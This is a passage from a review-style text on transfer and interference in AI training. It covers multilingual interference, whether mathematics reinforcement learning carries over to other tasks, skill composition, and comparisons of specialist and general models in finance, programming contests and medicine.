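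Another large experiment found almost no curse. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400 in a model with 3 billion weights, while always giving it 40 billion tokens of English. The loss on English was 2.678 with either number of languages. This is less surprising given that most of the added languages have very little text on the web, so adding them barely changed what the model read. When the researchers gave small languages a larger share of the training text, the model got slightly worse at English, with the loss rising from 2.675 to 2.707.

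The two studies also divided their data differently. Foroutan and colleagues kept English from losing any data, whereas Longpre and colleagues divided the text evenly, so each new language reduced the amount for the others. A developer with a fixed budget faces the second situation. The order in which languages were added didn't seem to matter much. When Foroutan and colleagues started with English or a few major languages and added the rest later, interference was no lower by the end.

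### Does scale remove negative transfer?

If tasks interfere because they compete for weights, larger models should show less interference. Some of the newest evidence supports this. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (October 2026) covers models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, even though the original languages kept the same data and training. A larger model trained on the full set of languages beat the smaller models on all five. Extra capacity can therefore make up for the loss, but some interference may remain, because a large model trained on fewer languages might have done better still.

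More training data does not fully make up for a model's limited size. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (September 2026) tested a model of fixed size that learned to turn informal spellings into standard ones. On average, the model did best with two or three languages. With twelve, its performance was about 40% lower, even though each added language increased the total amount of training data. When the total was held constant, performance fell by about 52%.

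Models may not need so much extra room to handle more languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meaning has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so each doubling of that number requires the same increase. Khan's bound requires growth in proportion to the number of tasks, but only if the tasks are unrelated, and languages mostly express the same meanings. The paper's measurements of real models still showed a curse, and its size varied with the data and the amount of computation. Current training methods therefore seem to use far more room than they need.

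The clearest evidence on harm comes from the vision maps in Sachdeva and colleagues' study. Positive transfer increased steadily as models grew from 3 to 7 to 32 billion weights, while negative transfer followed no consistent trend and was sharpest in the 7-billion-weight model. The largest group of tasks that all helped one another grew from three or four to nine in the largest model. That group of nine included matching parts of objects by their use, which had tended to harm other tasks in the two smaller models. But the largest model also had four tasks that all harmed one another, including matching similar points on different objects, the task whose training helped others most consistently.

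Standley and colleagues' older results show the same pattern. Their larger network had much bigger average gains, but eight of its 20 one-way effects were still harmful, compared with nine in the smaller one. Scale seems to increase the benefits of sharing more reliably than it removes the harm. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, so they don't settle what happens in the largest current models.

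If a developer keeps adding tasks to a model of fixed size, performance on some of them should therefore eventually get worse. This may partly explain MedGemma 1.5's lower score on SlakeVQA, but only a larger MedGemma trained on the same data, with the same prompts, would show how much of the drop was due to the model's limited size.

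## Does reasoning learned in one domain carry over to others?

Languages share meanings and vision tasks share images, so learning one language or vision task can help with another. Reasoning might carry over more widely. A person who learns to break a geometry problem into steps, check each step and start again after a mistake can use the same habits to plan a journey or find a bug in a program. Developers have trained language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. If the habits carry over, training on one easily checked subject could improve performance in many others.

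### What mathematics training did to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models with freely available weights. Developers had trained these models to work through problems step by step, and all of them did well at mathematics. The researchers compared each model with the one it started from, on three groups of four benchmarks:

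- mathematics
- other reasoning, meaning coding, graduate-level science, planning and medical exam questions
- tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, following formatting instructions, spotting false statements and judging how long everyday events take

For each benchmark they calculated the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. They averaged these gains within each group and defined

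Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics)

An index of 50 means a model's relative gain on the other tasks was half its relative gain on mathematics. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks.

| Model | Starting model | Further training | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Base | Demonstrations | 33.4 | −3.1 |
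| OpenThinker3-7B | Instruction-tuned | Demonstrations | 25.9 | −28.0 |
| S1.1-7B | Instruction-tuned | Demonstrations | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| LIMO-32B | Instruction-tuned | Demonstrations | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | Base | Demonstrations | 147.7 | −56.6 |
| General-Reasoner-14B | Base | Reinforcement learning | 262.9 | 38.9 |
| SimpleRL-7B | Base | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 11.4 |
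| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | Base | Reinforcement learning | 88.5 | 76.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Base | Reinforcement learning | 15.8 | −6.8 |

Huan and colleagues concluded that most of the models failed to transfer their gains. That seems too harsh for reasoning tasks, since 14 of the 15 models they list individually had a positive index on them. The losses were mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. All nine models trained on demonstrations (worked solutions to imitate) got worse at those tasks, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved.

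The starting models could explain some of this contrast. All six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which often answer in the wrong form and can gain a lot just by learning the right one. Seven of the nine models that learned from demonstrations started from models that already followed instructions, so they had more existing ability to lose. The General-Reasoner pair shares a starting model, but its training data covered subjects such as chemistry and business, so its high scores don't show how far training on mathematics alone carries over.

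Huan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For the demonstrations, a larger model wrote solutions and the researchers kept those with correct final answers, so this training was a kind of distillation. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

Both methods worked about equally well on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition. Training on demonstrations raised the base model's score from 13.0% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.7%. Outside mathematics, both methods raised the scores for graduate-level science and planning. On the other six benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the score and demonstrations lowered it. The coding score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9% with demonstrations.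 The score for following instructions rose from 69.2% to 70.0% with reinforcement learning but fell to 42.3% with demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning seems to have changed the model less than training on demonstrations did. Huan and colleagues asked the models to write a resignation email, then checked how the base model would have ranked each token they chose. The ranking had shifted for 14 tokens from the reinforcement-learning model and for 158 from the model trained on demonstrations. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are better suited to working through an equation than to a resignation email. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successful answers, so the model is less likely to pick up another model's habits.

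However, the index overstates how broadly reinforcement learning helped. This model's index for tasks that need little reasoning was 29.3, mostly because of CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. The model's CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which counts as a 182% gain because the starting score was so low. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

### The same problems, different results

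In a more recent experiment, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effects also depend on which model is trained. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. They then tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of them.

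| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
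| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen's gain and Gemma's loss may not reflect a general difference between the two model families. Google had already trained this Gemma model to answer questions (the "IT" in its name stands for instruction-tuned), whereas the Qwen model was a base model. On planning, the two started 15 points apart and finished about one point apart, so some of Qwen's gain may be what Gemma had already learned from instruction tuning. Gemma also learned much less mathematics from the problems, so it had less to transfer.

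The results for Qwen don't fully match those of the earlier study either, even though both teams used the same base model, nearly the same problems and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Huan and colleagues reported small gains in following instructions and spotting false statements, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of about 7 points on both. Huan and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Cheng and colleagues for 200, but the teams must also have tested the models differently, because the base model scored 10.7% on the planning benchmark ACPBench in the first study and 54.3% in the second. Much of Huan and colleagues' large gain in planning may therefore have come from better-formatted answers.

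Formatting also explains at least one failure on ToolUse. A prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, which required one call to a fact-finding tool. The original Qwen model made the call and stopped. After mathematics training, it made the same correct call but did not stop. It asked for the tool's output, simulated the rest of the conversation and called the tool again, so the grader marked it wrong.

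Training on demonstrations hurt performance outside mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, as in the earlier study. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. Both scored zero on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements. Guessing would get some answers right, so the models had probably stopped answering in a form the grader could read. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why they suited the smaller Qwen model better than Gemma. They also raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark, to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% for reinforcement learning, so a developer who cares only about mathematics might still choose demonstrations.

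Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made both models slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. On one test, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%. None of the training problems involved harmful requests, so developers can't assume that training will preserve an ability just because the data doesn't involve it.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

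A higher score could mean that a model can solve problems it couldn't before, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve. To tell these apart, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts.

On BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets, mathematics training raised Qwen's success rate on a single try from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved within 1,024 tries from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's single-try rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the share it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 16% to 30%. It had become less reliable on the puzzles it could already solve while finding solutions to others. In one puzzle, the blue box had to pass through a neighbouring square before going to its target. The original Gemma model failed all 1,024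 times, and the trained one succeeded 749 times.

The reverse pattern was more common, especially in mathematics. On AIME 2024, Qwen's single-try rate doubled, but the number of problems it solved within 1,024 tries fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. The original model had solved one of the two lost problems only three times and the other only once, so the drop could easily be chance. On AIME 2025, the number solved within 1,024 tries rose from 23 to 25.

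Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved problems before and after training. They collected 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. Another AI model described the strategy in each response and grouped similar strategies, without being shown which version had produced each response. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training had narrowed the range of methods Qwen used.

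But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding problem, the program had to find places where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 base responses compared every pair of positions. After training, 11 of 16 responses used binary search, which halves the list of candidates at each step.

This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model, because training may have made a rare strategy common. If the base model uses a strategy 2% of the time, there's a 72% chance that none of 16 responses will use it.

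### A model of strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model that has two stages. The language model first chooses a strategy for a problem, then executes it. The chance of a correct answer is

sum over valid strategies of (chance of choosing the strategy × chance of executing it correctly)

Reinforcement learning rewards strategies that solve the training problems. In the theory, each strategy gets support from every training problem it can solve, with more weight for problems that resemble the new one. If training continues to its limit, the model uses only the strategies with the most total support. The probability that the other strategies had is divided among these in proportion to their original probabilities.

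Suppose the base model uses search with probability 0.5, algebra with probability 0.3 and simulation with probability 0.2 on some new task. Training favours search and algebra equally. These two had a combined probability of 0.8, so the new probabilities are

- search: 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625
- algebra: 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375
- simulation: 0

If the model executes every strategy perfectly, its success rate on a task that only algebra can solve rises from 0.3 to 0.375. On a task that only simulation can solve, it falls from 0.2 to 0. If the model gets algebra right only 80% of the time, the success rate on the algebra task rises from 0.24 to 0.30.

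The same training therefore helps one task and ruins performance on the other, even though the model's skill at algebra and simulation has not changed. Similarity between problems determines how strongly a preference carries over, much as gradient alignment determines how strongly the effect of a single training step carries over. Whether the preference helps depends on what the new task requires.

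The theory also shows how training can raise a model's score on one try but lower it over many. On a test of ten questions, nine of which need search and one of which needs simulation, training raises the average single-try success rate from 47% to about 56%. With 1,024 tries, the original model would almost certainly solve all ten questions, while the trained model can never solve more than nine.

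Training can also make more problems solvable in practice without teaching the model a new strategy. Suppose the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the only valid strategy on each try. It then has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 tries. If training removes invalid strategies that made up 99% of its attempts, the chance per try rises to 1 in 100, and the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 1,024 tries. Something like this could have happened on BoxNet.

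These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- All problems draw on one fixed library of strategies.
- The model's internal descriptions of problems stay fixed, and training changes only how it uses them to choose strategies and answers.
- The training problems don't interfere with one another, so the model can learn them all.
- Training runs until the model stops changing, with a tiny but non-zero penalty for departing from the base model.
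- Training doesn't change how well the model executes a strategy on the new task.

The example also depends on search and algebra having exactly equal support. If the training set included one more relevant problem that only search could solve, search would have the most support and algebra would disappear as well. Real training runs stop long before this limit, so an actual model would lose strategies more gradually.

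In this theory, training on demonstrations causes a model to lose more strategies, because it preserves only those the demonstrations use. If they all used search, the model would lose algebra, even though algebra could solve the same training problems. This fits the wider losses both teams measured.

The theory helps explain how transfer and forgetting can have the same cause, but it hasn't helped much in predicting which will happen. Cheng and colleagues used it to explain results they already had. Predicting the effect on planning, for example, would require knowing which strategies planning needs and how closely the model associates each planning problem with the training problems. Some of the losses, such as the extra tool calls about axolotls, also have little to do with choosing a strategy.

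### Does code help with other reasoning?

Many people expect training on code to improve reasoning in general, because writing a program requires spelling out each step and keeping track of intermediate results. Cheng and colleagues tested part of this idea by training another copy of Qwen on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems, for the same number of training steps.

Training on coding problems also improved Qwen's mathematics. It scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. This 13.1-point gain was larger than its gains on two general coding benchmarks, which were 1.4 and 6.6 points. Its planning score rose from 66.1% to 72.1%, and it solved 67% of the BoxNet puzzles within 1,024 tries, up from 51%. But its performance at calling tools and following instructions fell a little further.

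After training on the mixture of mathematics and code, Qwen also failed some coding problems that the base model could solve. One was to sum the differences between every pair of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After the training, every program the model wrote was too slow. This is consistent with the model losing a strategy, even though some of the training was on code.

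All the versions of Qwen started from the same base model, so the experiment measures the effect of coding problems in reinforcement learning, not code in pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues varied the amount of code in pretraining, but tested only how well the models then learned Python. Measuring how code in pretraining affects other reasoning would require two base models trained with the same amount of computation, one with code and one with ordinary text in its place. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a coding model plans well because of the code or because of the rest of its training data.

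### Can a model combine skills it learned separately?

A model could also have all the skills a task needs and still fail to combine them. This matters for general capability because combinations of skills far outnumber the skills themselves, and nobody can train a model on all of them.

Well before current models, researchers doubted that neural networks could carry reasoning from one domain to another. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni studied recurrent networks, a design mostly abandoned for language models, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Nouha Dziri and colleagues examined the question in transformers in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using tasks such as multiplying whole numbers. These results are now historical because the systems tested were much weaker than today's.

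Dziri later worked on a more direct test with Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*. They used reinforcement learning to teach a model with 7 billion weights two mathematical skills separately, then gave it problems that needed both. In one case, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

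- x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)
- x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. Running the two practised procedures one after the other would not find it, because x² + 1 has no real roots. The model has to treat factors of polynomials the way it treats factors of numbers.

Training improved the separate skills, sometimes by a lot. Accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rose nearly 70 percentage points, from a starting point of 13%. Most gains on problems that combined skills were small, around 6 points, and there was no gain on the polynomial problems. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, but those gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills with a similar one. Some of the failures may have occurred simply because the model hadn't mastered every separate skill. Its accuracy at one pattern-matching task, for example, rose only from 6% to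 22%.

The results were better when training included combinations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, so it was unlikely to have seen combinations of them in pretraining. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats it, then f turns "abc" into "cba" and g turns that into "cbacba".

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a summary that shares the work's title, describes how the researchers separated individual skills from the ability to combine them. Each operation had an uninformative name, such as "func_16", and the model first learned it with its definition in view. The researchers then withheld the definitions and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for the correct final string.

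Yuan and colleagues found that when this second stage used only single operations, the model got better at those but didn't learn to combine them. This agrees with the *OMEGA* result. When they included pairs of operations, the model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and longer chains. On chains of three or more operations, it stayed well ahead of the original model even when both had many attempts at each problem. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers didn't produce the same improvement.

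The ability to combine operations also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a player has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. A model that had practised combining string operations did better at Countdown than one that hadn't, provided it already knew the arithmetic. This suggests that combining operations is a separate skill that a model can learn in one domain and use in another.

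In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) showed that models trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and could find expressions with unfamiliar structures. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and continued to have trouble with expressions that had most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). The difficulty of a combination therefore depends on its structure as well as its number of steps.

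Practice at combining also helps with more realistic mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. The researchers trained models with and without these pairs and tested them on chains of three problems.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Accuracy without pairs in training | Accuracy with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
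| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Models of all four sizes improved, although the chains are easier to assemble than the *OMEGA* problems. A model can solve the problems in a chain one at a time, carrying each answer forward, without having to invent a method that merges two others.

Reinforcement learning may not be enough to get a model to start combining skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to chain calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts produced large gains when the earlier fine-tuning data included some two-part chains, but no gain when it included only single calculations, even though the model knew how to do each part. The researchers note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

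The difference may come from how hard the combined training problems were. A model can only learn through reinforcement learning from problems it sometimes solves. If it completes each part correctly half the time, it will solve a quarter of two-part chains but only about 3% of five-part chains. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which would have given their model more successes to learn from. Neither study tested this explanation.

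Pretraining also affects whether a model can later learn useful combinations of basic steps. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that pretraining has to organise those steps into procedures, which reinforcement learning can then shorten and reuse. Exposure to the steps alone isn't enough. Code could be a good source of such procedures, since programmers build large functions out of smaller ones, but the experiment didn't test code.

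The newest results, reported in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), suggest that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising the skills alone may not prepare a model to combine them. For example, an agent that can search a database and update a calendar may still need practice at using the search results to decide what to put in the calendar.

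## Do general models outperform specialists?

A hospital can choose between a general AI model and one tuned on medical data. If general models outperform specialists even in the specialists' own fields, useful knowledge will tend to concentrate in one model, and connecting specialists will add little. If specialists still perform better in their fields, a system that can use several of them could outperform any single model.

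Some published comparisons test a specialist against the model its developers started from, which shows what the tuning added. Others test it against the best general model, which is usually far larger, and show which of the two a hospital should use. Many specialists beat their starting model but lose to the best general one.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to build one model for many kinds of task. A single network with about 1.2 billion weights learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them, but half is a low bar for a system meant to replace specialists. Gato showed that one set of weights could hold that many skills, and robotics researchers later took up the idea in policies for many kinds of robot.

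### Finance in 2023

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained its own language model on a mix of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, gives its size as 50.6 billion weights and compares it with general models of the same period. Later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on several of the same public tests and collected results for small models that other teams had trained for one task each. Scores are out of 100.

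| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

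GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks they share, with its largest lead on the task that required calculation. Training on financial text did help BloombergGPT on the sentiment task, where it outscored three general models of its own generation, which scored 51 to 53. The financial text helped less with finding names, where GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half BloombergGPT's size, scored 61.0. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the comparison can't separate the effects of broad training and a bigger model.

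The small models did best on the narrow labelling tasks. A conditional random field, a statistical method much older than language models, was best at finding names when trained on agreements very like those in the test. When it was trained on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2. Its advantage depended on training with similar documents, and it would have been useless for almost any other task.

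### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI built a specialist and a more general successor within a few months of each other, and described both in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. To build it, OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

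For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs. It ran them on test inputs that it had also generated, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. OpenAI measured what each step added using ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests:

| System | Codeforces rating |
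|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with the extra programming training | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, an early version | 2724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to the model's rating, and three quarters of that gain came from the software around the model rather than from changes to its weights. The next general model, o3, scored almost as far above the specialised model without any of the contest-specific software.

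The general model o3 also outscored the specialist o1-ioi on the 2024 olympiad problems. At the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, and it would have averaged 156 if it had picked its submissions at random. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. During training, o3 had also learned its own method of checking a fast program, which was to write a slow but simple one and compare their answers.

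However, o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so this compares two generations of models as well as a general model and a specialist. OpenAI did not report how much o1-ioi's contest procedure would have improved o3's results. A similar procedure did help another general model a year later. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, write many programs, group them by behaviour and submit from the best groups in turn. It reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems.

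In mathematics, too, a general model has outscored earlier specialists. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems for them and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators marked its work. OpenAI claimed the same score for an unreleased general model, using graders it had recruited itself. Gemini had some preparation for the contest, because Google had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

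### Medicine

The largest set of matched pairs comes from medicine. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers and gave each model a win rate summarising how it did against the others. The medical training that produced MedGemma raised Gemma 3's win rate from 0.321 to 0.378 at 4 billion weights and from 0.461 to 0.502 at 27 billion.

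Neither came close to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the leading general model, which scored 0.663. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general reasoning model, scored 0.483 with only 4 billion weights. It comes from a different model family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that a small medical model may gain more from reasoning training than from medical text.

The benefit of tuning also depends on the test. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, a set of questions based on real clinical records. Several medical models, including the small MedGemma, had improved on exam questions but did worse on MR-Bench than the general models they came from. The paper's explanation is that developers tune mostly on exam questions and synthetic data. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested 95 models on text from clinical practice, also found that most medical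 variants scored lower than their general counterparts.

The evidence against larger medical models is weaker. Baichuan-M3, with 235 billion weights, scored about the same as its starting model on Warner and colleagues' checkable questions (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly higher on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). On *LiveMedBench* (2026) it scored 25.6%, far below the general model GPT-5.2 (39.2%) but above Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%), also a general model. Whether a general model outperforms it therefore depends on which one a hospital would otherwise use.

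#### The dispute over clinical tools

Doctors often use medical AI through finished products, such as OpenEvidence, that look up and cite research. Two studies compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that general models did better than specialised clinical tools in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, which summarises the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for the clinical tool OpenEvidence. On simulated health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on questions from practising doctors. One reviewer thought the first version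 had fundamental flaws in its design and conclusions, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness, even though the general models could search the web.

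Much of the disagreement may come from where the questions originated. Feng and colleagues drew theirs from OpenEvidence's users, and note that Vishwanath and colleagues took theirs from a ChatGPT service for organisations. Doctors may ask the two products different questions. OpenEvidence also ran the physician survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it. But OpenEvidence still led, by a smaller margin, when the questions came from HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI created (+14.1 for accuracy), and among doctors who had no OpenEvidence account. The earlier study used 12 graders from one institution, who scored each answer separately.

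Medical systems ranked first and second out of ten in the newest comparison, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Physicians wrote its marking schemes, in which every medical claim links to a passage of published evidence. A response that contained a dangerous error scored zero for that question.

| System | All questions | Cases with a stated question | Laboratory reports with no stated problem |
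|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 0.563 | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| OpenEvidence (medical) | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Kimi-K3 (general) | 0.446 | 0.442 | 0.345 |

OpenEvidence finished second, but it nearly tied with Kimi-K3 and came only seventh on the cases with a stated question. Baichuan-M4's lead is much larger. The materials were in Chinese, but language alone probably doesn't explain that lead, because the general models closest behind Baichuan-M4 on the cases with a stated question also came from Chinese developers.

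All ten systems answered at least 311 of 319 questions correctly when they only had to recall guidelines. They differed when they had to apply evidence to a patient, but no system was best at every part of this. Baichuan-M4 was the best at matching a patient's results to the relevant evidence and the worst at turning them into recommendations. Zhao and colleagues tested only two medical systems and used OpenEvidence through its website, and they warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general.

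Neither study that favours OpenEvidence shows whether its advantage comes from the model's weights, its library of sources or the software around them. If it comes from the sources and software, a general model could use them too. There is also little evidence about whether any of these systems improves patients' health, as the journalist Spichak points out in a news article on the dispute.

### Where specialists keep an edge

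The strongest cases for specialists involve data that language models rarely see in a usable form. AlphaFold 3 predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its sequence. AIFS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put into routine use in February 2025, takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts how it will change. Scientists mostly compare AIFS with physics-based forecasts, so its success is weak evidence of how a general model would do with the same training data. In medicine, MedGemma similarly learned to describe tissue slides only from a very large set of them. Specialisation can also leave gaps. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist medical models did poorly on rare kinds of medical image, for which general models were a reasonable alternative.

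A slightly worse specialist can still be the better choice if it is cheaper to run. On *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, against 80.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger system. MedGemma did best on factual questions and fell well behind the leading general models at writing management plans. The economic case for building agents out of small specialised models rests on such savings. But small or open models are not always cheaper to run. Warner and colleagues estimated that GLM-4.7, the best open general model in their test, cost more per question than the most efficient commercial ones, because it wrote over five times as much text as GPT-5.2 before answering. Medical tuning made Baichuan-M3 noticeably cheaper than the model it came from, because it wrote less.

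Speed matters when a person is waiting. The code editor Cursor uses a specialised model, Tab, to suggest the next edit as a programmer types. A better suggestion from a large model is no use if it arrives after the programmer has moved on.

Specialists can also make their answers easier to check, even when they know no more than a general model does. A computer can verify a proof that AlphaProof writes in Lean, whereas a proof in ordinary language needs an expert reader. In the physicians' ratings, OpenEvidence had its largest lead (+38.8) in source quality.

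### Do abilities rise together?

Comparing scores across many models is another way to examine whether capability is general. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at coding and science, a common factor may underlie all three.

Researchers usually look for a common factor with principal component analysis. They put each benchmark's scores on the same scale, then find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. The analysis also gives its eigenvalue, a measure of how much it varies, and

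share of variance explained = eigenvalue of the first component ÷ number of benchmarks

When two benchmarks have a correlation r of zero or more, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + r. Dividing it by the number of benchmarks gives the share of variance that the first principal component explains. A correlation of 0.8 gives 1.8 ÷ 2, or 90%. Two unrelated benchmarks still give 50%, and five unrelated ones give 20%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many benchmarks were used.

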